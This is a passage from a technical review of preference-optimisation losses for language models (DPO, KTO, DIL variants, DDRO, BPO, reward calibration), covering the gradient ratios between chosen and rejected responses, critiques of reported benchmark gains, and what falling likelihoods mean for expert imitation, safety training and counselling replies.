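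KTO prefers separated movement too, but it does little to correct a response that has gone far in the wrong direction. Its push is strongest at a log-ratio of zero and fades on both sides. For a chosen response at −5, the upward push is under 3% of its initial strength, whereas DIL-BCE's has nearly doubled. (In the version that Yuan and colleagues give, KTO measures both log-ratios from a shared reference point instead of zero, and a factor β can stretch the scale.)

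### The gradients stay coupled

When the loss has separate terms for the chosen and rejected responses, the coefficient d_w depends only on the chosen response and d_l only on the rejected one. But these coefficients multiply the same two gradients as in DPO, so the responses remain coupled.

Separating the losses does not by itself change the direction of the first training step from DPO's. Both log-ratios are zero at that point, so d_w and d_l are equal in all five losses. In the worked example, where the gradients have lengths 1 and 1.5 and the cosine between them is 0.8, this step makes both responses less likely.

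The losses differ from DPO only after the log-ratios have moved. With fixed gradients and small steps, the worked example leads to these outcomes:

| Loss | Where d_w/d_l settles | Chosen response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|---|
| KTO and DIL-BCE | 1.57, inside the band | Rises | Falls about as far as the chosen one rises |
| DIL-UKL | 1.875, the upper edge | Rises | Stops falling at a log-ratio of −0.63 |
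| DDRO | 1.875, the upper edge | Rises | Stops falling at a log-ratio of −0.36 |
| DIL-LSIF | 2.36, above the band | Rises | Rises half as fast |

DIL-BCE does well here because both of its coefficients adjust. As the chosen response becomes more likely, the push on it weakens, which offsets the weakening push on the rejected response. The chosen log-probability falls by only about 0.03 before it starts to rise. DIL-UKL and DDRO keep d_w at 1, so the ratio climbs until the rejected response's probability stops falling. In DIL-LSIF, d_w grows as the chosen response becomes more likely.

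As with the NLL term, a real run could do better than this, because the band moves during training.

### A success on Mistral-7B and a failure on Pythia-2.8B

Chen and colleagues compared DIL-BCE with DPO on Mistral-7B. The margin grew under both losses. Under DPO, the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses both fell, while DIL-BCE lowered the rejected one without driving the chosen one down. They note that this separation may begin only after an early stage, which is consistent with a ratio that starts at 1.

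On Pythia-2.8B, DDRO's ratio left the disentanglement band, and the log-probabilities did not follow the intended pattern. Whether the ratio stayed in the band predicted this failure better than the form of the loss did.

Chen and colleagues don't say which edge DDRO's ratio crossed, and its formula allows both. When the rejected response becomes less likely, d_l shrinks towards zero and the ratio can pass the upper edge. If the response becomes more likely instead, d_l grows quickly and is infinite once the response's probability has doubled. In a 200-token response, raising each token's probability by 0.35% is enough to double the probability of the whole response. Updates from other pairs could easily cause such an increase, so an implementation needs a rule for handling this case.

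On the smaller Pythia-410M, the ratios for both DDRO and DIL-UKL tended to stay near an edge of the band. The worked example predicts this, at least for the upper edge.

### Reward calibration step by step

Instead of designing another loss, Chen and colleagues adjust the gradients of an existing one. Their method, reward calibration, aims for the centre of the band. Each training step works as follows:

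1. Compute the log-probabilities of both responses as usual.
2. Calculate d_w and d_l from the formula of the loss, and divide them to get the current ratio r.
3. Estimate the lengths of the two gradients and divide the rejected one's by the chosen one's to get the target ratio r*.
4. Smooth these estimates over recent steps.
5. Calculate k = √(r*/r), multiply the chosen response's gradient by k, and divide the rejected response's gradient by k.

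The new ratio is k² × r, which equals r*. The product of the two coefficients does not change, so strengthening one push weakens the other by the same factor.

For DPO in the worked example, r is 1 and r* is 1.5, so k is about 1.22. One step then raises the chosen log-probability by 0.24 and lowers the rejected one by 0.37. Without calibration, the step lowers them by 0.20 and 1.05. The method can also correct a ratio that is too high. An NLL weight of 1 gave DPO a starting ratio of 21, at which both log-probabilities rose. Calibration would cut the upward push to about a quarter of its strength and make the downward push almost four times as strong.

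To rescale the gradients, the code replaces the preferred response's log-probability z with k × z + (1 − k) × z and treats the second z as a constant when it computes gradients. The two terms add up to z, so the value of the loss stays the same, but the gradient is multiplied by k. For the rejected response, the code uses 1/k instead of k.

Chen and colleagues estimate the gradient lengths from the last layers only, as they did when measuring the band. Because estimates from single pairs are noisy, they keep a moving average of the logarithms of both coefficients and both gradient lengths. The amount of smoothing hardly mattered for DPO on Pythia-2.8B. The average benchmark score stayed between 28.4 and 29.0 across five smoothing settings, compared with 26.9 without calibration.

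A final rule limits k using the cosine between the current gradients, to keep smoothing from pushing the ratio out of the band. The paper says this guarantees a ratio inside the current batch's band, which seems too strong because the limits are centred on the smoothed target and the current gradients may have quite different lengths. A pair with nearly parallel gradients has a very narrow band, which the smoothed target could easily miss.

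The method needs no extra model or forward pass. Averaged over eight losses, the projected training time for Mistral-7B rose from 11 hours to 11 hours 22 minutes, or 3.3%. For Pythia-2.8B, any difference was within the normal variation between runs. The increase was more noticeable for Pythia-410M, from 50 minutes to 59, because training updated all its weights and each step was short.

### The effect on both responses

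Reward calibration is the best available test of the band because the calibrated and uncalibrated runs share a model, a dataset and a loss formula. On both Pythia models and Mistral-7B, calibration moved the ratio closer to the centre of the band for most losses. The log-probability of the chosen response then more often stayed level or rose slightly while that of the rejected response fell. This happened with DPO, which lowered both log-probabilities without calibration, and with CPO, which tended to raise both.

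On Qwen2.5-7B, the log-probability of the chosen response drifted down under DPO, and calibration made the log-probabilities more stable. Calibration made little difference under DIL-BCE, where they were already fairly stable. The margin usually kept growing, though not always at the same rate as without calibration.

These results support the theory well, but they come from plots of single runs, and Chen and colleagues do not report how much either log-probability changed.

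### Where the benchmark gains come from

Chen and colleagues trained each model for one epoch on UltraFeedback. They tested it on knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, using six tests for the two larger models and four for Pythia-2.8B. The table shows average scores without and with calibration. TI-DPO is a version of DPO that gives more weight to tokens estimated to be important.

| Loss | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Pythia-2.8B |
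|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 24.26 → 36.44 | 44.80 → 45.28 | 26.91 → 28.77 |
| SimPO | 36.36 → 36.37 | 45.52 → 45.78 | 26.54 → 28.84 |
| CPO | 35.86 → 36.25 | 45.30 → 45.31 | 29.17 → 29.53 |
| TI-DPO | 36.20 → 36.20 | 45.07 → 45.18 | 27.13 → 28.44 |
| DIL-BCE | 36.39 → 36.34 | 43.72 → 45.05 | 28.30 → 28.72 |
| DIL-LSIF | 36.23 → 36.38 | 45.12 → 45.35 | 27.36 → 28.78 |
| DDRO | 16.53 → 36.34 | 45.25 → 45.20 | 29.63 → 28.28 |

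The two enormous gains, for DPO and DDRO on Mistral-7B, look much less impressive in the individual scores:

| Run on Mistral-7B | MMLU-Pro | BBH | ARC | MuSR | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 11.66 | 29.12 | 22.70 | 41.53 | 2.93 | 37.60 |
| DDRO | 11.66 | 29.12 | 22.70 | 35.71 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| DPO, calibrated | 30.31 | 44.83 | 60.92 | 41.67 | 2.70 | 38.21 |
| DDRO, calibrated | 30.26 | 44.78 | 60.84 | 41.40 | 2.63 | 38.13 |

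Without calibration, DPO and DDRO got identical scores on three tests, to two decimal places. Guessing would give about 25% on ARC, where most questions have four options, and little more than 10% on MMLU-Pro, where they have up to ten. Two different models would be unlikely to match so exactly unless their answers no longer depended on the questions. The gains of 12 and 20 points from calibration therefore came from rescuing two collapsed runs, which is useful, rather than from improving models that already worked.

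The collapse under DPO is also strange because the model still solved school mathematics problems on GSM8K about as well as the calibrated one, which a collapsed model should not be able to do. When Chen and colleagues trained with uncalibrated DPO for two epochs instead of one, the average score was 36.84, close to the 36.93 for calibrated DPO. A faulty evaluation of the one-epoch model seems at least as likely as a collapse that a second epoch of the same training reversed.

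Apart from those two runs, calibration changed the Mistral averages by at most 0.4 points. The comparison of training lengths also includes a row labelled "Baseline", with an average of 36.13. If this is the model before preference training, none of the working one-epoch runs changed the average by more than about 0.3 points.

The gains on Pythia-2.8B are more convincing. Calibration raised the average for six of the seven losses in the table, and also for IPO (from 26.70 to 28.98) and DIL-UKL (from 28.30 to 28.55). Many of the individual differences are still small compared with the standard errors, which are one to three points on some tests.

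However, better separation did not always come with better scores. DDRO on Pythia-2.8B, the run that failed to separate the responses, had the highest average score of any loss on that model, calibrated or not. Calibration lowered its average by 1.35 points. On Qwen2.5-7B, DIL-BCE gained the most, although its log-probabilities were already fairly stable.

The results in open-ended conversation were closer to what one would expect. Calibrated Pythia-2.8B models were compared with baselines on AlpacaEval 2.0, with DeepSeek V3.2 as the judge. The calibrated DPO model won 70.56% of the time, and the calibrated DIL-BCE model 51.43%.

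### Normalised gradients and token masks

Yuan and colleagues had suggested two designs of their own in 2024, though they reported no experiments on either.

Normalised preference optimisation divides each response's gradient by its own length:

weight change = C × (g_w / length of g_w − g_l / length of g_l)

Normalisation gives the same ratio as reward calibration. In the worked example, the chosen log-probability rises by 0.2 × C and the rejected one falls by 0.3 × C. Normalisation is more precise because it applies to each pair exactly, without smoothing, but it requires separate gradients for both responses of every pair, which take a lot of compute in a large batch. Dividing by the lengths also changes the step size, so the learning rate needs adjusting.

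Neither method changes the angle between the gradients, so neither can help much when the gradients are almost parallel. Sparse preference optimisation tries to change it. Since shared words had the most similar gradients in the GPT-2 experiments, the proposed loss compares only the tokens that distinguish the two responses. A learned mask gives each token a confidence value and drops tokens whose value is below a threshold. A penalty on the number of remaining tokens keeps that number small.

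Masking the shared words would remove the small losses that add up over a long shared ending. But the mask is trained to lower the loss, so it may not pick out the right tokens. If a shared word has become less likely in both responses, the margin is largest when the mask drops it from the chosen response and keeps it in the rejected one. Nothing would then oppose the downward push on that word. Using the same mask for shared words in both responses would avoid this.

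The closest evidence comes from TI-DPO, which weights tokens by importance but keeps d_w and d_l equal. On Pythia-2.8B, its ratio often dropped below the band and both log-probabilities fell, much as under DPO. This suggests that moderate changes to the token weights are not enough, but the test is indirect because TI-DPO reweights tokens instead of removing them.

### A balanced margin

Rebalancing doesn't have to involve measuring gradients. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *BPO*, replace DPO's margin with whichever of the two responses has made less progress:

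loss = −log σ(β × min(W, −α × R))

BPO stands for Balanced Preference Optimization, and the constant α, between 0 and 1, is the "gap adaptor". (Kim and colleagues' BPO is a different method, which estimates density ratios using Bregman divergences, a family of measures of how far apart two quantities are.)

With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the loss starts at 0.69. It falls to 0.60 for separated movement (+2 and −8) and rises to 0.97 for both the joint fall and the joint rise. If the chosen response has become less likely, lowering the rejected response's probability can't compensate, because the minimum then depends only on the chosen response.

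Each step pushes on only one response of a pair. If W is smaller than −α × R, d_l is zero and the step raises the chosen response. Otherwise d_w is zero and the step lowers the rejected one. The ratio d_w/d_l for a single step is therefore infinite or zero, which is outside the band when the cosine is positive. But the two kinds of step alternate, and their average can be inside it. In the worked example, the average ratio is 1.57 for α = 1 and 1.38 for α = 0.3, both between the edges of 1.2 and 1.875. DPO-Positive alternates in a similar way but settles at the lower edge, where the chosen response only stays level.

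The constant α also determines how far each response moves. A smaller α weakens each downward step on the rejected response but makes such steps more frequent. Once the two terms are in balance, W equals −α × R, so with α = 0.3 the rejected log-probability falls by about 3.3 for every 1 that the chosen one rises, while with α = 1 they move equally far. Sun and colleagues describe a smaller α as relaxing the pressure on rejected responses, which seems to be backwards.

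The paper also proves that the chosen response becomes more likely than under the reference model by at least a certain factor. But the proof assumes that the balanced margin has already reached a given positive value, which is only possible if the chosen response has already become more likely. The proof doesn't show that training reaches this value, and it might not if the gradients are nearly parallel.

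Sun and colleagues tested the method by having models write eight solutions to each problem in a large mathematics set and pairing a correct solution with an incorrect one. They tracked both log-ratios with α = 1 and several loss functions. The chosen log-ratio declined throughout training under every loss function with the ordinary margin, but stayed positive and kept rising with the balanced margin. They also plot the rejected log-ratio, but give no numbers and discuss only the chosen one.

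The table shows average accuracy on five sets of competition-level problems for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 35.0% |
| DPO | 41.0% |
| SLiC | 41.7% |
| IPO | 43.1% |
| Cal-DPO | 43.6% |
| DPO-Positive | 44.9% |
| BPO with DPO's logistic loss, α = 0.3 | 44.5% |
| BPO with SLiC's cut-off loss, α = 0.3 | 46.7% |

BPO scores 5.7 points higher than DPO on this model. The 11.7-point improvement over DPO reported in the abstract is actually the improvement over the untrained model. When both methods use the logistic loss, BPO's lead over DPO falls to 3.5 points, and it scores slightly below DPO-Positive. About 4.7 of the 5.7 points come from AIME 2024, where BPO solved nine of the 30 problems and DPO solved two.

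The balanced margin beat the ordinary one under all six loss functions, by 0.4 to 5.0 points. BPO also beat DPO on three other models, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where accuracy rose from 18.8% to 28.9%. Given these consistent gains, the benefit is probably real, at least in mathematics. But the best scores came from α = 0.3 with the cut-off loss and α = 0.5 with the logistic loss, while Sun and colleagues plotted log-ratios only for α = 1. The plots therefore don't show how the log-ratios changed in the most accurate models.

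## Whether achieving both makes a better model

Experiments from 2026 give mixed evidence on whether a model improves when its chosen responses become more likely and its rejected ones less likely. Gate-DPO usually produced both changes and did well in a small set of comparisons, while DDRO scored well on Pythia-2.8B without producing both.

Researchers also disagree about whether a fall in the chosen response's probability is a problem. That depends on what the training pairs are for and which responses gain the probability that the pair loses.

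### Two readings of a falling chosen response

Many researchers treat the fall in the preferred response's probability as a defect. An annotator marked that response as the better one, so a model that becomes less likely to write it seems to have learned the wrong thing from that half of the pair. Two earlier results support this view. On GSM8K, DPO with an NLL term scored 11 points higher than plain DPO, and in the refusal experiment, DPO made two chat models comply with more unsafe requests.

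Rafailov and colleagues argue in *From r to Q* that we should expect likelihoods to fall under DPO, because training takes probability away from responses that the reference model already favoured.

In the optimal solution to the KL-penalised problem from which DPO is derived, a response's log-ratio is reward/β − log Z, so the response should become more likely than under the reference model only if its reward exceeds β × log Z. This threshold is an average of the rewards of all the responses the reference model might write, with extra weight on the best ones. The extra weight grows as β shrinks.

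A chosen response can be well above the ordinary average and still be below the threshold. Suppose a model has four possible responses to a prompt, A, B, C and D, and the only training pair prefers B to C. The table shows their probabilities before training, in the best solution for β = 1, and in a third model that has the probabilities of A and D reversed.

| Response | Reward | Before training | Best solution | A and D swapped |
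|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (not in the data) | 10 | 0.10 | 0.640 | 0.00006 |
| B (chosen) | 8 | 0.40 | 0.347 | 0.347 |
| C (rejected) | 5 | 0.30 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| D (not in the data) | 0 | 0.20 | 0.00006 | 0.640 |
| Average reward | | 5.7 | 9.2 | 2.8 |

The chosen response's reward of 8 is far above the average of 5.7 but below the threshold of 8.14, so the best possible model writes that response slightly less often than before. The last two columns show an excellent model and a terrible one with the same chosen probability, rejected probability and DPO loss, so no measurement on the training pair can tell them apart.

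The argument therefore explains why a fall may be right, but it doesn't show that every fall is safe. Rafailov and colleagues warn that DPO after SFT on the chosen responses lowers the likelihood of all the training data in favour of extrapolated responses, which could cause over-fitting. The pair in the example contains no information about A or D, so which of them gains the probability depends on how the network generalises. This also separates Razin and colleagues' benign cases from their catastrophic ones.

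The defect view also has a weakness, because it assumes that the chosen responses are good. Morimura, Sakamoto and colleagues (2024) argue in *Filtered Direct Preference Optimization* that raising a poor chosen response does more harm than lowering a good rejected one. They reason that a model that becomes less likely to write a few good responses can still write many others, whereas any probability a poor response gains must come from other responses.

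Their method filters the data before every epoch. The model writes its own response to each prompt, a reward model scores both that response and the chosen one, and the method drops the pair if the model's own response scores higher. In their experiments with a small Pythia model on AlpacaFarm, poor data hurt DPO more than it hurt reinforcement learning with a separate reward model, and filtering improved DPO on data of mixed quality.

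This reasoning assumes that DPO raises the probability of the chosen response, which it often doesn't. When the probabilities of both responses fall, a poor chosen response does less damage of this kind. The concern is stronger for remedies that keep the chosen response's probability up, because an NLL term trains the model to imitate whatever response the annotators preferred, even if it is poor.

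### Log-probabilities compared with the quality of answers

Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, compared response likelihoods with model quality. They trained Cohere's 7- and 35-billion-parameter Command R models for one epoch with DPO, IPO or a hinge loss similar to SLiC-HF, trying six values of each method's main setting. During training they recorded the average log-probability per token of chosen and rejected responses on held-out pairs. They then used a reward model to compare the trained models' answers to 433 prompts with answers from GPT-3.5-Turbo and several other models.

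Models with a higher chosen log-probability did not reliably give better answers. The estimated probability of winning was often highest when the chosen log-probability was in the middle of its range, and a curve with one bend fitted the results about a quarter better than a straight line. The best models did not combine the highest chosen log-probability with the lowest rejected one. Under DPO and IPO, very wide gaps between the two were associated with worse answers, especially after 1,000 steps.

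Early in the DPO and IPO runs, the log-probability of the preferred responses fell while the model's answers became better and more varied. Shi and colleagues suggest that the model was becoming more likely to use other good wordings.

Shi and colleagues also describe two signs that the fall has gone too far, both based on the ten most likely next tokens. One is a drop in the entropy of these ten, a measure of how evenly they share their probability. In the DPO and IPO runs, this entropy first rose and then fell, and the answers often started to get worse when it turned. Their explanation is that the chosen response's tokens had by then become less likely than their competitors, and probability was concentrating on the competitors, much as in the squeezing effect.

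In the hinge-loss runs, entropy kept rising, but the ten tokens together lost probability to the rest of the vocabulary. This makes the output more random and can make a model switch languages mid-answer. A fall in the chosen response's log-probability can therefore accompany either too much concentration of probability or too little.

Although a higher chosen log-probability was an unreliable sign of better open-ended answers, models with a higher one did score better on NaturalQuestionsOpen and TriviaQA, two sets of short questions that test factual recall.

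This evidence is mostly correlational. A smaller β lets the chosen log-probability fall further, but it also lets the rest of the model's behaviour drift, so comparing β values can't isolate the effect of that fall. Differences in model quality could instead come from the overall distance from the reference model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) is consistent with this explanation, since it found similar over-optimisation trends across KL budgets for DPO, IPO and SLiC in models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters.

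Shi and colleagues came closer to an intervention in one part of their work, where they added an NLL term to DPO with four weights at each of three values of β. Answer quality hardly changed when the term had little effect on the chosen response's log-probability, and sometimes got worse when the term raised it. This is decent evidence against making the chosen response as likely as possible, at least for general chat, although a reward model judged the answers and its scores are only a proxy for human judgement.

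### Learning from good responses, bad responses or both

Training on one half of the signal alone can also show what that half contributes. In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) studied when a model needs training that lowers the likelihood of some responses, which they call a negative gradient, and when it can learn by imitation alone.

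One study began with a toy problem in which each response was a string of ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100. Using fixed data, it compared training that only imitated the best responses with training that also lowered the probability of the worse ones. The second method learned faster. Across the study's experiments, lowering the probability of worse responses and training on fresh samples from the model helped most when the best responses were unlikely under the reference model. When the best responses were already likely, imitation could work well without either.

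Some tests of fresh samples used rewards based on answer length. In one, the reward favoured very short answers, which the reference model rarely wrote, and models trained on more recent samples of their own did better. In another, the reward favoured answers of about average length, and the age of the samples made little difference. In experiments on AlpacaFarm with Pythia-1.4B, recent samples also gave better results.

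Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, tested raising and lowering separately. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 mathematics problems. In each round, the model generated eight solutions to each problem in a batch, and an automatic check marked each solution right or wrong. One training method only raised the probability of correct solutions, and another only lowered the probability of wrong ones. PPO and GRPO, two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, did both.

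The table gives the percentage of test problems for which at least one of k attempts was correct.

| Training | MATH, k = 1 | MATH, k = 256 | AIME 2025, k = 1 | AIME 2025, k = 256 | AMC23, k = 1 | AMC23, k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 | 41.0 | 100.0 |
| Correct solutions only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 | 62.6 | 92.5 |
| Wrong solutions only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 | 60.9 | 100.0 |
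| Both (PPO) | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 | 62.0 | 97.5 |
| Both (GRPO) | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 | 61.7 | 97.5 |
| Both, with correct solutions at a tenth of the weight | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 | 62.0 | 97.5 |

Pushing down wrong solutions was enough to raise single-attempt accuracy on MATH from 63.2% to 75.7%, although the training never pushed a correct solution up. Pushing up correct solutions gave similar accuracy on one attempt but made the model's attempts too much alike. With 256 attempts, that model solved fewer problems than the untrained one on all three tests. (The differences on AIME 2025 at k = 256 are small, since one problem is worth 3.3 points.)

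The contrast was sharper for Qwen3-4B. This model can reason at length before answering, but Zhu and colleagues trained it with that mode switched off. Training on correct solutions alone did not improve the model and made it worse on MATH and AMC23. Training on wrong solutions alone raised its single-attempt accuracy on MATH to 94.0%, close to the 94.5% it achieves with the reasoning mode on.

These results seem to contradict Tajwar and colleagues, who describe imitation as spreading probability over all the good responses and lowering rejected responses as concentrating it on a few. The source of the responses probably explains the difference. A model that imitates a fixed dataset spreads probability over whatever the dataset contains, while a model that imitates its own correct samples reinforces the solutions it already favours and then samples them even more often. Tajwar and colleagues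 also list training on fresh samples as a method that concentrates probability.

### What carries over to fixed pairs

Zhu and colleagues' best mixture gave correct solutions a tenth of the weight of wrong ones, but this does not justify relying mainly on the rejected response in preference training on fixed pairs. In the worked example with gradient lengths of 1 and 1.5, a ratio d_w/d_l of 0.1 would be far below the disentanglement band and would make both responses in a pair less likely.

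An automatic check sorts every possible solution into right or wrong, and the two groups' probabilities add up to one. If wrong solutions as a group become less likely, correct solutions as a group must become more likely, and single-attempt accuracy measures this shift. A preference pair, however, covers only two of an enormous number of possible responses, so lowering the probability of the rejected one may just make another bad response more likely.

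Fresh samples allow training to correct itself. If probability moves from one wrong solution to another, the model soon generates the new one, the check marks it as wrong, and the next update lowers its probability. Fixed pairs don't provide this correction, so in the refusal experiment the models could become increasingly willing to comply with unsafe requests without any new pair to counter the change.

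Fresh sampling also limits how much each update lowers a wrong token's score. In Zhu and colleagues' analysis, the score of a wrong token with probability p falls in proportion to p × (1 − p), and every other token's score rises in proportion to p times its own probability. This is the formula for the squeezing effect with an extra factor of p, because a response affects the expected reward in proportion to how often the model writes it. The score of a wrong token with a probability of 0.02 therefore falls a fiftieth as much as it would under a loss based on log-probabilities.

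Ren and Zhu et al. describe nearly the same redistribution, but Ren treats it as a hazard and Zhu et al. treat it as a benefit. Both views can be right. Moving probability to the model's other likely answers helps when the mistake was likely and those answers are sound, as with a model that is already good at mathematics. It does harm when training keeps pushing down a response that the model would almost never generate. DPO can do this because it lacks the factor of p, which Gate-DPO's gate partly restores.

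The most transferable lesson seems to be that rejected responses should come from the current model and be replaced as it changes. This isn't enough if the labels are uninformative, as they were in the refusal experiment for pairs in which both responses were refusals. Zhu and colleagues tested only Qwen models, and they recommend their weighting when the model starts out strong.

### A small test with counselling replies

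*Rolling With Resistance* (Chen, Shen and Tang, 2026) compared imitation of good replies with DPO in motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that works with a client's mixed feelings about a change such as drinking less. When the client argues against changing, a counsellor can fail by dropping the goal (capitulation) or by arguing and lecturing (confrontation).

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on replies to clients in 298 situations from real transcripts. All the DPO runs used the same good replies, but the rejected replies showed one failure or the other. A separate judge model compared each trained model's replies with the original model's in 142 new situations. A score of 0.50 means no difference.

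| Method | Keeps the goal in view | Respects the client's position |
|---|---|---|
| An added instruction, without training | 0.45 | 0.81 |
| Imitation of good replies only | 0.35 | 0.52 |
| DPO with capitulation rejected | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| DPO with confrontation rejected | 0.40 | 0.61 |

Training the model to reject confrontation made it noticeably more respectful, but imitation did not. Rejecting confrontation also lowered the model's score for focusing on the goal. Chen, Shen and Tang attribute this to the push against confrontation, because the moves that pressure a client also keep the focus on the goal. This is plausible, but imitation lowered the score at least as much without any such push. The simple instruction in the prompt increased respect more than either kind of training and lowered the goal score less.

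Using capitulating replies as the rejected responses had almost no effect. The original model capitulated in only 8.5% of its own replies, so it had little capitulation to unlearn. By comparison, it was confrontational in 35%.

The pair's log-probabilities can be misleading. In a further test, all the rejected replies came from a script instead of from the model itself. After DPO, the model ranked about 80% of the training pairs correctly, but the replies it wrote did not change, because DPO had widened the margin by lowering the probability of replies the model was already unlikely to write.

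The study is small. Rejecting confrontation weakened the focus on the goal in all three trained models but increased respect in only two. The judge model is also imperfect. When three trained people repeated some of its comparisons, their majority agreed with the direction of its judgement in 76% of decided cases for the goal and 71% for respect.

### Imitating expert answers

When the chosen responses are expert answers that the model can't yet produce, they matter more than the rejected ones. If their probability falls a lot, the model is moving away from the examples it should learn from. The rejected responses still help, as the GSM8K results suggest, but mainly by marking common mistakes.

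The log-probability of expert answers to new prompts is a reasonable first check, because a model can memorise the training answers without learning the skill. It should come with a test of the model's own answers, such as checking whether its code runs or its solutions are correct. Zhu and colleagues' results are a reason to test both single attempts and many attempts, because a model that imitates too narrowly can do better on a single attempt while losing solutions it used to find.

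It also helps to check before training whether the preferred responses are worth imitating. Morimura and colleagues do this by comparing them with the model's own answers, which works if the reward model scores them accurately.

### Removing unsafe answers

In safety training, lowering the probability of rejected responses matters most. But the goal is to make a type of behaviour less likely, and the log-probability of a single rejected response can't measure that.

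A better measure is how often the model produces the unwanted behaviour, such as refusals, when it answers new prompts. Chen, Shen and Tang counted directive phrases such as "you should", which appeared in 31.0% of Qwen3-8B's replies before training and 22.1% after training against confrontation. On Qwen2.5-7B, where the judge found no gain in respect, the share fell only from 7.8% to 6.8%.

Measuring rare behaviour takes many samples. If none of 300 independent answers is unsafe, the true rate of unsafe answers could still be as high as about 1%, at the 95% confidence level. That would be very weak assurance for a model with millions of users.

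If the chosen response is a refusal, its log-probability may fall without harm as long as the model still refuses in different words. The total probability of safe answers has to rise, and the same samples can be used to measure it. A second test should check for damage to behaviour worth keeping, such as the counselling model's focus on the client's goal.

### Choosing between close alternatives

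Many pairs contain two acceptable answers, one slightly clearer or more accurate than the other. In these cases, neither answer's log-probability matters much by itself, because a better model may write something different from both. The difference between the two log-probabilities corresponds more closely to the annotator's judgement, which was a comparison, and it is often harmless if both log-probabilities fall.

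The natural measure for a model used to rank answers is how often it ranks new pairs correctly. If the model is used to write answers, people or an independent judge should compare its answers with the original model's without knowing which is which. These comparisons should account for length, because judges tend to favour longer answers.

Rafailov and colleagues' experiments show that a model's ability to rank responses can help it write better ones, but only up to a point. They used beam search, which keeps several of the most likely partial responses at each step, to find summaries with high likelihood under their DPO models. Keeping five at a time raised the win rate against the preferred summaries by 10 to 15%. Keeping more made the summaries much longer and lowered the win rate again, so searching too widely for likely responses can produce poor answers even from a model that ranks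 well.

For close pairs, looking at which tokens account for the margin is also useful. Rafailov and colleagues took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and inserted two errors, a salary of 250k instead of 38k and a management position instead of an entry-level one. The token-level log-ratios of a DPO model changed mainly at the errors. This is one hand-picked example, but it shows the desired result, which is a model that becomes less likely to make the mistake without becoming less likely to write the sentence around it.

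Close pairs are both valuable and risky as training data. According to *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026), Hamdan and Yuret found in 2025 that models learn much more from near misses than from random wrong answers. CHES filtering removes the pairs with the most similar representations, which may include many near misses. A near miss in mathematics may be worth keeping because the two solutions differ in a step that decides whether the answer is right. Two refusals with slightly different wording can have the same similarity score without differing in anything useful for the model to learn.
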